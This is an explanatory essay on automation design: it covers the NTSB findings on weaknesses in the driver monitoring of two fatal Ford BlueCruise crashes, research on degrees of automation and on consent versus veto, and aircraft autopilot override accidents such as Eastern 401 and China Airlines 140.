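A Level 2 car relies on its driver to notice what it misses, so whether the driver is watching is one of the most important facts for the two to share. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a hearing in March 2026 that drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to focus on phones or screens (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026). Cars estimate attention mainly from the steering wheel or a camera, and NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the weaknesses of both methods.

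A *steering-torque sensor* measures how hard the driver twists the wheel. It can detect a hand, but not where the driver is looking or what they are thinking about. A weight attached to the wheel may fool it, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, now tests for this. Before a 2016 crash at Williston, Florida, Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes, and the car had detected force from the driver for 25 seconds in total. After that crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to measure attention.

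A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence. The cars in the 2026 report were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. Software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen, and only looks at the windscreen count as attention.

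If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the visual warning. The alerts become more insistent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops. But a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the five-second timer.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, asks for more:

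| | BlueCruise in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP's requirements for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Many short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

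The comparison is a little unfair to Ford, because the NTSB used an October 2025 version of the European protocol, but it does show that better monitoring is technically possible.

Even so, a camera measures where the eyes point, and Ford did not design its camera to detect drowsiness or alcohol. A separate Ford feature uses the driver's steering to detect drowsiness, so it cannot work while the car is steering. A driver may also be watching the road, and be correctly recorded as looking ahead, but still not act. The NTSB cites research by Victor and others (2018) on drivers who detect a hazard but expect the car to deal with it.

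### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mach-E was travelling in hands-free mode on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and well lit, so the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds, and another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered away before hitting the Honda, and the Honda's driver died.

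The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car had alerted him to long looks away from the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked back and forth:

| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Each look at the road restarted the timer. The monitor classified the driver as attentive for all five seconds, with medium to high confidence. About two weeks later, he told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". The record of his eye movements contradicts both the monitor's classification and his own account.

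The European rules might not have caught this. The two long looks away total at least ten seconds within a 30-second period, enough for an alert, but the driver had about 13 to 16 seconds between those looks, and one two-second look at the road would have restarted the count. He had also gone back to the screen after two alerts, so a third might not have changed much. The three-second limit would have produced the second alert a couple of seconds earlier, which might have been more useful.

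### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and both men died. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved.

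The driver would have had about five seconds to see the Elantra, or nearly eight if she had been driving at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before, and the NTSB could not tell when that car moved out of her way.

The car had alerted her 26 seconds before the crash because she had looked away for a long time. But for the last five seconds, the monitor recorded her eyes on the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. The camera saved one picture, from two seconds before impact. It shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark object that resembles a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone to see whether she was using an app.

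They therefore tried the same position in a parked Mach-E. When a test driver looked at a phone held in front of him, upright or sideways, the monitor classed his gaze as on the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly classed his gaze as on the instruments. The phone blocked part of his view of the road, but the camera could not see it. The test shows that the monitor can class a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. It cannot establish what the woman in the crash was looking at, because it used only one driver, who was three inches taller than her.

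Alcohol was a major factor. The NTSB used a hospital test taken several hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when it happened. Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired at 0.08. She had also used cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse.

### Why the cars did not brake

Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control is designed to ignore any stationary vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving, although drivers might reasonably expect a car that controls its own speed to brake for one. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention this rule.

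Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars. It brakes only if the combined camera and radar data reach the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, the car detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level. It called for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio, the recording module failed to save the equivalent data. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to respond to a stationary vehicle under such conditions.

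For shared situation awareness, the drivers needed to know that, at their speed, the automation might not brake for a stopped car. Ford knew this but did not show it on the display or state it clearly in the manual. No driver-facing camera could make up for that omission. A permanent message above 65 mph might help, although drivers would see it on nearly every motorway trip and could learn to ignore it.

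The Philadelphia car probably also detected the reduced limit of 45 mph but did not use it. Its map gave the normal limit of 55 mph, but the NTSB thought its camera should have been able to read the 45 mph signs. An optional feature adjusts the cruising speed to the limit, and the car's speed implies that the driver had not turned it on. Even with it on, a driver could choose to cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit.

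### The findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation led to the distraction in both crashes. In Philadelphia it also blamed alcohol, and listed the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control as contributing factors. The evidence for overreliance is indirect, because the NTSB interviewed neither driver and inferred their reliance partly from where they had been looking. People also look at navigation screens when driving manually, and alcohol alone could explain a failure to react. The finding about the monitor is much stronger, because the monitor classed both drivers as attentive in the seconds before they hit a vehicle without braking.

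In a statement to CarPro, a motoring website, Ford said the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's criticisms, which mostly concern the design. For example, the timer restarted after 0.2 seconds because Ford had designed it to.

Ford also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents", in the version of its statement quoted by ArcaMax. This is true of the driver in Philadelphia, but police in San Antonio found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver. The man in the stopped Honda had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped there, but it does not explain why a sober driver failed to see him. Shepardson, a reporter, describes Ford's position more accurately, writing that the company noted that a Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

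The NTSB asked Ford to make the driver monitor count repeated short looks away, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and give alerts sooner. It also wanted Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to set tighter limits on speeding. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". According to CBT News, the board concluded that even an updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes.

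The NTSB's other recommendations went to the US government. It wants regulators to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, and to issue guidelines that encourage carmakers to design cars that keep drivers involved, for example by sharing the steering with them. It repeated an earlier call for technology that detects drunk drivers, on which regulators had missed a legal deadline of November 2024. It also wants cars to record what their automation was doing and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators.

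The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and extended the rule to all new cars in July 2026. When the NTSB published its report, the United States still had no performance standard for driver monitoring.

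## Deciding what the automation may do unattended

The designer of an automated car must decide what it should do when it is behind a slow lorry and cannot confirm that its driver is watching. The car could ask before overtaking, overtake and tell the driver afterwards, or do something in between. Letting the car do less unattended may not make the driver both safer and more comfortable, because an arrangement that keeps a driver alert may also be tiring. Safety and comfort therefore need separate evidence.

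### Five ways to overtake a lorry

| Option | What the car does | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | Shows that the next lane is clear and leaves the steering to the driver | Stays behind the lorry |
| Act after consent | Asks "Overtake?" and waits for a button press | Stays behind the lorry |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces that it will overtake in four seconds | Overtakes |
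| Act and report | Overtakes, and displays "Overtaking slow lorry" as it does so | Overtakes |
| Act silently | Overtakes | Overtakes |

Researchers call it *management by consent* when automation acts only after the operator approves, and *management by exception* when it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. The two can look almost identical on the screen, with the same message and button. But if the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't respond, the automation acts only under management by exception.

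The table covers only choosing an action and carrying it out. Before that, the car has to gather information (there is a van) and analyse it (the van will have passed in three seconds). The *degree of automation* rises as a machine takes over later stages of this sequence, or does more of the work within a stage. This concept is more general than the levels of driving automation.

### Better until it fails

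The usual prediction about safety is the *lumberjack effect*, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of a computer that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. Surgeons should do better with a more automated version than with a simpler one while the computer works, but worse if it fails.

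The prediction rests on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which covered 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Result | Experiments | Average score |
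|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine work, somewhat less effort and worse recovery. These are averages, and results varied widely between experiments. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

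The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. Their scores were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and recommended leaving operators some part in the choice wherever recovery matters. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery.

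Automation can help operators a lot without making choices for them. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, had five experienced operators check the health of five simulated aircraft against a paper list. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and the operators found most faults late. The researchers then changed the display to mark each value as normal, a warning or a fault, and to show all the aircraft at once. Checking then took two minutes, and the operators noticed most faults early, after five seconds on average, even with ten aircraft. They were no quicker at finding a fault's cause, which had taken 13 minutes. The same five people took part each time, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but probably not a change from minutes to seconds.

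Operators can come to depend on simple aids too. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people in a simulated air traffic control task who had both a simple aid, which highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and a more advanced one. The highlighting could help when the advanced aid failed. But when the highlighting failed too, people were worse at noticing the failure, apparently because they had let the highlights direct their attention. A designer who keeps a simple aid as a backup should check that the two aids cannot fail from the same cause, as the receiver and the position alarm did on the Royal Majesty.

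### Is the middle best?

If too much automation dulls the operator and too little overloads them, an intermediate level might be best. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed this in 1995, after an experiment in which people kept better situation awareness and recovered better from failure at intermediate levels. Endsley and David Kaber got a more mixed result in 1999. In the meta-analysis's scoring of their experiment, more automation went with better routine performance, better situation awareness and, oddly, higher workload, but there was practically no trend in recovery after a failure.

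Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that there is no ideal middle level, because each step up seems to improve routine performance but worsen recovery. However, their method was poorly suited to finding one, because a score based on rankings picks up only steady rises and falls. If recovery were best in the middle and poor at both ends, the score would be close to zero, as it was for Endsley and Kaber's experiment. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that a middle level is always best, but it does not rule out that one is best for a particular task.

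"Middle" is also a vague instruction, because the middle of the table includes both acting after consent and acting unless vetoed. If a distracted driver doesn't respond, the automation waits under the first and acts under the second.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) presents the strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect. It analyses an experiment in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, with computer guidance at four degrees of automation, from none upwards. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and performance after a failure did not measurably change.

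Skraaning and Jamieson later described the task in detail. For about half an hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small valves. One failed, which left a relief valve stuck open and stopped the automated procedure. The crew could solve the problem by closing a second valve in the same line. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then made the stuck valve matter, and finally the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the fault again.

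Wickens and colleagues objected that the plant had failed, not the computer guiding the crew. A system that keeps working while it helps people manage faults could well improve their performance. The distinction may matter little to a crew whose procedure has just stopped, but it limits what the experiment can show. The computer visibly got stuck, but it never recommended a wrong step, which is the failure that ought to hurt an operator who depends on it most.

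The measure of situation awareness is the weakest part of the study. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers counted how often the operators agreed with experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that no measure has been properly validated for this kind of work, and that pausing the simulator to ask questions disrupts the work. Both points are fair, but ratings of importance still don't show that the crew knew the state of the plant at the time.

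Skraaning and Jamieson have a better answer to the objection about sample size. Only eight crews took part, so the study could have missed a real decline in performance. But when they added two more scenarios from the same series, which gave them a 94% chance of detecting the kind of effect they were looking for, they still found no difference in response time or task performance. Endsley also suggested that crews who had met one stuck valve would expect the next. Skraaning and Jamieson say that many did not: some crews never found the solution, and others found it but failed to use it promptly in a later scenario.

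As automation increased, the operators rated their cooperation with it as worse and reported more difficulty staying in the loop. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight, while Skraaning and Jamieson suspect that unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation could explain them. Earlier research on air traffic controllers found that people can lose awareness without noticing, so such ratings are poor evidence either way.

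At least one other plant study also contradicted the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, re-examined four experiments. In one from 2009, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by for failures. A search of the records found 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop and 127 in which they were not. After experts had examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the expected decline was absent. In another experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no other measurable effect, but most participants were engineers working alone, and use of the system was optional.

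Experts had classified six scenarios in a 1998 experiment as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm this by counting how many automatic devices were active and for how long, but almost any scenario could come out high or low depending on the formula. A rule that relates the degree of automation to safety is hard to apply to real plant work if nobody can say how automated an hour of that work is. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so results from simple tasks may not carry over at all.

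That seems too strong. They list six experiments with experienced people or realistic tasks that mostly fail to show the lumberjack pattern, but the list gives no result for performance after failure in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with airline pilots. The 2014 meta-analysis cites that experiment as a case where automation improved routine work but worsened results when it was wrong. Nuclear studies also disagree. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that the more automated ones improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness.

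Both sides recognise a weakness in the laboratory evidence. Shayne Loft, whom Skraaning and Jamieson quote, notes that in most experiments the automation fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Pilots and plant operators usually know which conditions cause trouble, which may partly explain why trained crews cope better than students. A designer should treat the lumberjack effect as a risk to test for with real operators, especially where the automation chooses the action, rather than as a law that predicts how much worse they will do.

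### What consent catches, and what it misses

Requiring consent seems to combine automation's speed with human judgement, but only if the person can tell what they are agreeing to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight descents in which the automation offered to carry out instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in. Pilots often missed the conflict, particularly under time pressure.

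*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, for example an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not expect. The pilots in the experiment were especially bad at noticing implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they had asked.

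Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of aircraft on which entering a new landing runway also deletes the altitude limits programmed for the descent. The computer removes them because they may no longer apply. Pilots tend to confirm the new runway and look no further, because they don't know to expect the deletion. Similarly, a driver who agreed to overtake on the motorway might not notice that the car had also raised its cruising speed by 10 mph.

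A request for consent should therefore list everything that will change, including side effects, and make the unexpected items stand out. If changing to runway 27 would also delete four altitude limits, the request should read "Change to runway 27 and delete four altitude limits?"

Few studies directly compare consent and veto. Porat and colleagues report an experiment by Ruff and others in which one person controlled several remotely operated vehicles. People did better when the automation needed their consent than when it acted unless vetoed, and better than under manual control. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), each participant managed four simulated military aircraft with orders to destroy a set of targets. Automation that acted unless vetoed gave the best results on several measures, but it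 also led to aircraft destroying friendly targets more often.

The veto would look best on an average score, but few commanders would accept that trade-off. Cummings and Mitchell, apparently describing the same experiment, saw signs of *automation bias* under the veto (people went along with the computer when they should have questioned it). The mistaken attacks are a warning, but with only about three people at each level, their number can't give a reliable rate.

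In a related experiment, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and in one condition the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in that condition than when everything was automatic, possibly because having to make the decision kept them attentive.

But more decision support did not always help. The worst results in the study by Mitchell and colleagues came from a level below the veto, where the computer predicted busy periods and offered ways to relieve them. Participants used the predictions to try to perfect the whole schedule for all four aircraft when they needed to deal with the next few minutes, and this overwhelmed them.

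### Comfort is partly effort and partly control

The evidence on comfort conflicts, because people often prefer the arrangement that gives them more to do, even though less automation seems to make them work harder. In the 2014 meta-analysis, workload tended to fall as automation rose, but the trend was borderline. Six experiments found less workload, two found more and four found no difference.

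*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for automation that acts only with their consent, mainly because they wanted control. When they had little time, a lot of work or a less critical task, their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless they veto it. About 78% had been surprised by automation at some point, so their caution had some basis. However, these were stated preferences, and the pilots' wish for control is as much about responsibility as comfort. In the experiment with 757s, pilots consented to things they should have refused, so requiring consent does not guarantee that pilots are in control.

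Unlike pilots, office workers have no duty to supervise the automation when it controls a window blind. A blind that comes down at the wrong moment endangers nobody, but only the occupant can judge whether the room is comfortable. A sensor on the outside wall can't detect glare on a particular screen, or whether the person using it would accept some glare for the sake of the view. Even so, the system shouldn't ask before every movement, because on a day of passing clouds the questions would be more annoying than the movements. It makes more sense to let the blind move, put a switch within reach, and have the system leave the blind alone for a few hours after somebody uses the switch, so that the occupant doesn't have to keep overriding it.

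A robot arm that feeds a person who cannot use their hands needs a different balance. Each approval may take physical effort, such as a head movement, so being asked about every part of the motion could be exhausting. But a spoon that arrives while the person is still chewing is worse than a blind that moves when nobody wants it to. The user could choose the food and signal when they are ready for the next bite, while the robot decides the path of the arm. Both arrangements are based on reasoning about the task, and occupants and patients would have to try them before anyone could call them comfortable.

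People seem to want control over the choices they care about, without having to approve the rest. Reducing unattended action for every kind of choice also makes them approve the ones they don't care about.

### When there is no time to ask

At 70 mph, a car travels about 63 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to read "Brake?" and press a button. That may be the whole distance to the obstacle, so emergency braking has to act first and inform the driver afterwards. In the BlueCruise crashes, the cars did too little on their own.

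Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which fighters such as the F-16 carry, can act when the pilot is unable to respond, for example after losing consciousness in a hard turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up when almost no time remains. It is designed to wait that long because acting earlier would keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose. The system hardly ever needs to act when the pilot is conscious and competent.

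Some tasks are also too difficult to do manually. Olson's example is an automatic landing in very poor visibility, where a pilot who distrusts the automation cannot simply take over and land by hand.

Unattended action can still be unsafe. Skraaning and Jamieson report a proposal to count rear-end collisions caused by automatic braking as a type of automation failure. Requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes, as Ford did, reduces the risk of these collisions, but the car will then fail to brake in more real emergencies.

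Asking operators for approval too often does harm even when they have time to respond. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment in which one person supervised a group of uncrewed vehicles while an automated planner offered new plans at three different rates. Frequent new plans could create a high workload and make the whole system perform worse, although each plan may have been an improvement. People who get many harmless requests are also likely to start approving them without thinking.

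### Automation that changes its own level

The best option depends on how busy the operator is, so a machine could switch between options as the work changes, an approach called *adaptive automation*. Johnson (2025) presents this approach, along with intermediate levels of automation, as a way to reduce the trade-off between routine performance and recovery. Some evidence supports tailoring it to the individual. According to Porat and colleagues, Wilson and Russell found more potential benefit in adjusting automation to each operator than in using settings based on a group average.

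Suppose the motorway car normally asks before it overtakes, but stops asking in heavy traffic to avoid distracting the driver. That matches what pilots said they wanted in the survey, but the car has now switched itself from consent to veto just when the driver is least likely to notice. A driver who expects a question will take silence to mean that nothing is about to happen. Adaptive automation therefore adds the worst kind of uncommanded mode change, one that alters the operator's duty. The list of modes should include every level of automation and every trigger for changing level.

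Letting the operator choose the level of automation avoids the surprise but adds a task. Calhoun and others, whose work Porat and colleagues summarise, gave pilots of simulated uncrewed aircraft four control modes to switch between, from manual control to prepared manoeuvres. The results were promising, and the pilots wanted more flexibility. In another experiment, Calhoun's group varied the level of automation separately for two closely linked tasks, assigning sensor jobs to vehicles and planning their routes. People performed better when both tasks had the same level. When the levels differ, the operator has to remember which task needs a response.

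A cautious compromise is to let the machine propose a change in the level of automation and have the operator confirm it. When there is no time for confirmation, the machine should announce the change clearly and not switch back until the operator has had time to catch up.

### Approving a software agent's plan

The same choice arises with software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, many of which can show a plan and wait for approval. Olson and Sarter's experiment suggests that people are likely to miss it when a plan does more than they expected. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a customer database will probably notice if the plan has the wrong goal, but is less likely to notice that the agent's way of removing duplicates also deletes every customer without an email address. A long list of commands is no easier to check than a screen full of altitude limits. Experiments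 would be needed to show whether office workers miss such things as often as the pilots did.

The agent could state the consequences in the user's terms ("This will delete 412 customers") and pause again if it has to depart from the approved plan. It could also run on a copy first, so that the user can inspect the result, and discard it if necessary, before anything is permanently deleted. An option to turn off approval requests for the rest of the session is convenient, but it also changes the mode, so the user should be able to see, even an hour later, that it is still on.

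### A rule for choosing

Whether to ask depends on how often asking changes the outcome for the better. Suppose a proportion *p* of the automation's proposals are wrong, and the operator catches a share *h* of those. The operator also blocks or delays a share *f* of the good ones. If a wrong action does harm *H*, losing a good one costs *L*, and each question costs *c* in time and attention, then asking is worthwhile when

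*p* × *h* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* + *c*

If automation is wrong once in 100 times, and the operator catches half the errors but also blocks 2% of the good proposals, a wrong action has to be about four times as harmful as a lost good one before it is worth asking the operator. That is true even if asking takes no time or effort. If the operator catches only one error in ten, the ratio rises to about 20. Designers tend to think about the harm of a wrong action, *H*, and assume that the share of errors the operator catches, *h*, is close to one, but the 757 pilots show how risky that assumption is.

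Nobody will know these numbers exactly at the design stage. Three questions capture most of what they depend on:

1. **Is there time for the operator to notice, judge and respond?** If not, the automation should act and report when doing nothing would be worse, and otherwise leave things alone.
2. **Can somebody undo the action cheaply?** If so, the automation can usually act and report, as long as the operator will notice a mistake while it is still easy to correct.
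3. **Can the operator judge the proposal from what they can see?** If so, ask for consent to actions that are hard to undo. If not, a request for consent only moves the blame. The designer should provide better information or stop the automation from proposing the action.

Giving the operator a veto suits the narrower case where there is a little time to respond, but the lack of a response is itself a reason to act. Acting without telling the operator is reasonable only for small, routine corrections that don't change the operator's duties or the effect of the operator's next input.

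| Action | Time to ask? | Easy to undo? | Can the operator judge? | Option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steering corrections within the lane | No | Yes | Yes, from the road | Act silently |
| Emergency braking | No | No | Not in time | Act and report |
| Lowering an office blind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Act and report (the movement is the report) |
| Slowing to a stop when the driver does not respond to alerts | A few seconds | Partly | Perhaps not | Act unless vetoed |
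| Overtaking a lorry | Yes | Not halfway through | Yes, with the mirror | Act after consent |
| Deleting customer records | Yes | Only with a backup | Only if the request lists them | Act after consent |

The answers can change during a single trip. In daylight, a driver can check the mirror and give informed consent to overtake a lorry. In heavy rain at night, with dirt on the rear sensor, neither the driver nor the car can judge the gap, so the car should stay behind the lorry without prompting the driver.

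## Letting the operator override

Even when a designer carefully limits unattended action, the automation will sometimes do the wrong thing, and the operator will need to override it. The natural inputs for an override are the controls the operator would use without automation, such as the steering wheel, the pedals or the control column. People reach for these in an emergency without thinking about modes, but they also bump them, lean on them and press them out of habit.

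The UN regulation on steering equipment, in a 2008 text on EUR-Lex, gives the usual principle that a driver can override steering assistance at any time "by deliberate action". The operator may know something that is not available to the automation. Deciding what counts as deliberate is difficult, because automation that yields to every touch will give up control when nobody wants it to, but requiring clearer evidence of intent may cause it to resist or ignore an operator who is right.

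### What each kind of override leaves behind

An override can turn off the automation, suspend it or turn off part of it. *Full disconnection* returns every task to the operator until they engage the automation again. A *momentary override* lasts only as long as the operator's input, or a little longer. A *partial override* turns off one function and leaves the others running.

| Override | Example | Mode it leaves behind | Likely mistake |
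|---|---|---|---|
| Full disconnection | Pressing the disconnect button on an aircraft's control wheel | Manual | Not realising that nothing is automatic any more |
| Momentary | Pressing the accelerator to go faster for a few seconds under cruise control | The same mode as before, once the driver lets go | Being surprised when the automation resumes |
| Partial | Pushing the column so that the autopilot stops holding altitude but keeps its heading | A mixture of manual and automatic | Relying on the function that has gone |

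Partial overrides need the most care, because the operator has to remember which functions are left. Each mixture belongs on the list of modes.

The table also helps in deciding what a car's brake pedal should do. A driver who brakes for a hazard does not want the car to speed up again the moment they lift their foot, so a momentary override is a poor choice. Ending only the speed control would leave a car that steers but does not brake, which is one more mode to explain. Full disconnection is simpler, but it makes accidental switch-offs like those in Gothenburg more likely. With a short message such as "Off: brake pressed", the driver would at least know what had happened. A momentary override suits the accelerator better, because a driver who presses it usually wants more speed only for a while.

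### Flight 401: an override that nobody noticed

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew of the Lockheed L-1011 broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot while they worked on the light. About six minutes later the aircraft flew into the Everglades. The crash killed 99 of the 176 people on board, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

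The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes an autopilot that pilots could partially override. While it was holding an altitude, a firm push or pull on the control column ended the altitude hold. The autopilot then held the aircraft's pitch (how far the nose pointed up or down), adjusting it whenever a pilot moved the column, and kept following the selected heading. But holding pitch does not necessarily maintain altitude. With the nose slightly lower or the engines producing less thrust, the aircraft would descend, and this autopilot would not correct the descent.

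The flight recorder shows a small downward jolt 288 seconds before the crash, as the captain was telling the second officer to go below and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB suggested that the captain might have pushed the column as he turned to speak. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and about 30 seconds later a slight nose-up input stopped the descent. The first of several reductions in engine power began 160 seconds before the crash. Together with small nose-down movements of the controls, these reductions started a descent that the crew did not notice.

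When the altitude hold ended, the autopilot was still engaged, so its engage lever didn't move and no disconnect warning appeared. The only signs were that a light went out on the panel below the windscreen and the letters "ALT" disappeared from each pilot's display. The pilots had to notice that something was missing, which the students choosing between crewless vehicles also found hard. The first officer had a good chance to notice shortly after the jolt, when he used the autopilot's panel to select a new heading.

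A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet off its altitude, but nobody mentioned it. An air traffic controller saw an altitude reading of 900 feet and asked how things were "comin' along". He didn't mention the altitude because his radar sometimes displayed false readings for a few sweeps. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." He then asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet.

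The investigators also found that ending the altitude hold took a force of 15 pounds with one of the aircraft's two autopilot computers and 20 with the other. If the captain's computer was in use, a push between those values would have ended the hold while the first officer's display still showed "ALT". The NTSB did not consider the mismatch critical because it thought the crew had probably been using the other computer, in which case both displays would have been correct. It gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes. That is fair, since the altimeters were working, but the autopilot's design made the mistake easy because a push could end the hold and the only indication was a light going out.

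### Flight 140: an autopilot that pushed back

China Airlines flight 140 had almost the opposite problem. On 26 April 1994, the first officer was flying an Airbus A300-600R by hand towards the runway at Nagoya, Japan. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever as the aircraft descended through 1,000 feet. Pilots use this lever, which is on the throttles, to abandon a landing and climb away. The engines sped up and the aircraft rose above its approach path. The crew then engaged the autopilots with the go-around mode still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the column forward to descend.

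An airliner's tail has two surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The pilot's column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of a larger surface called the stabiliser. The stabiliser can also tilt, so that the pilot or autopilot does not have to hold a steady force. On this aircraft, pushing the column moved the elevators but did not stop the autopilot from tilting the stabiliser. As the first officer pushed harder to keep the nose down, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser further to raise the nose, until the stabiliser reached its limit.

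For a while the two roughly cancelled out, and the crew continued the approach, unaware of how far out of balance the aircraft was. As it slowed towards a stall, an automatic protection added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took the controls and decided to climb away. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

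The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists 12 factors that contributed to the A300 crash in Nagoya, including the pilots' insufficient understanding of the mode change and of the autopilot's override function, which the manufacturer's manual described unclearly, and the lack of a direct warning that the stabiliser was out of position. Knowing the mode was apparently not enough, since the University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya* reports that the captain noticed the go-around mode, but about 40 seconds passed before the first officer disconnected the autopilot.

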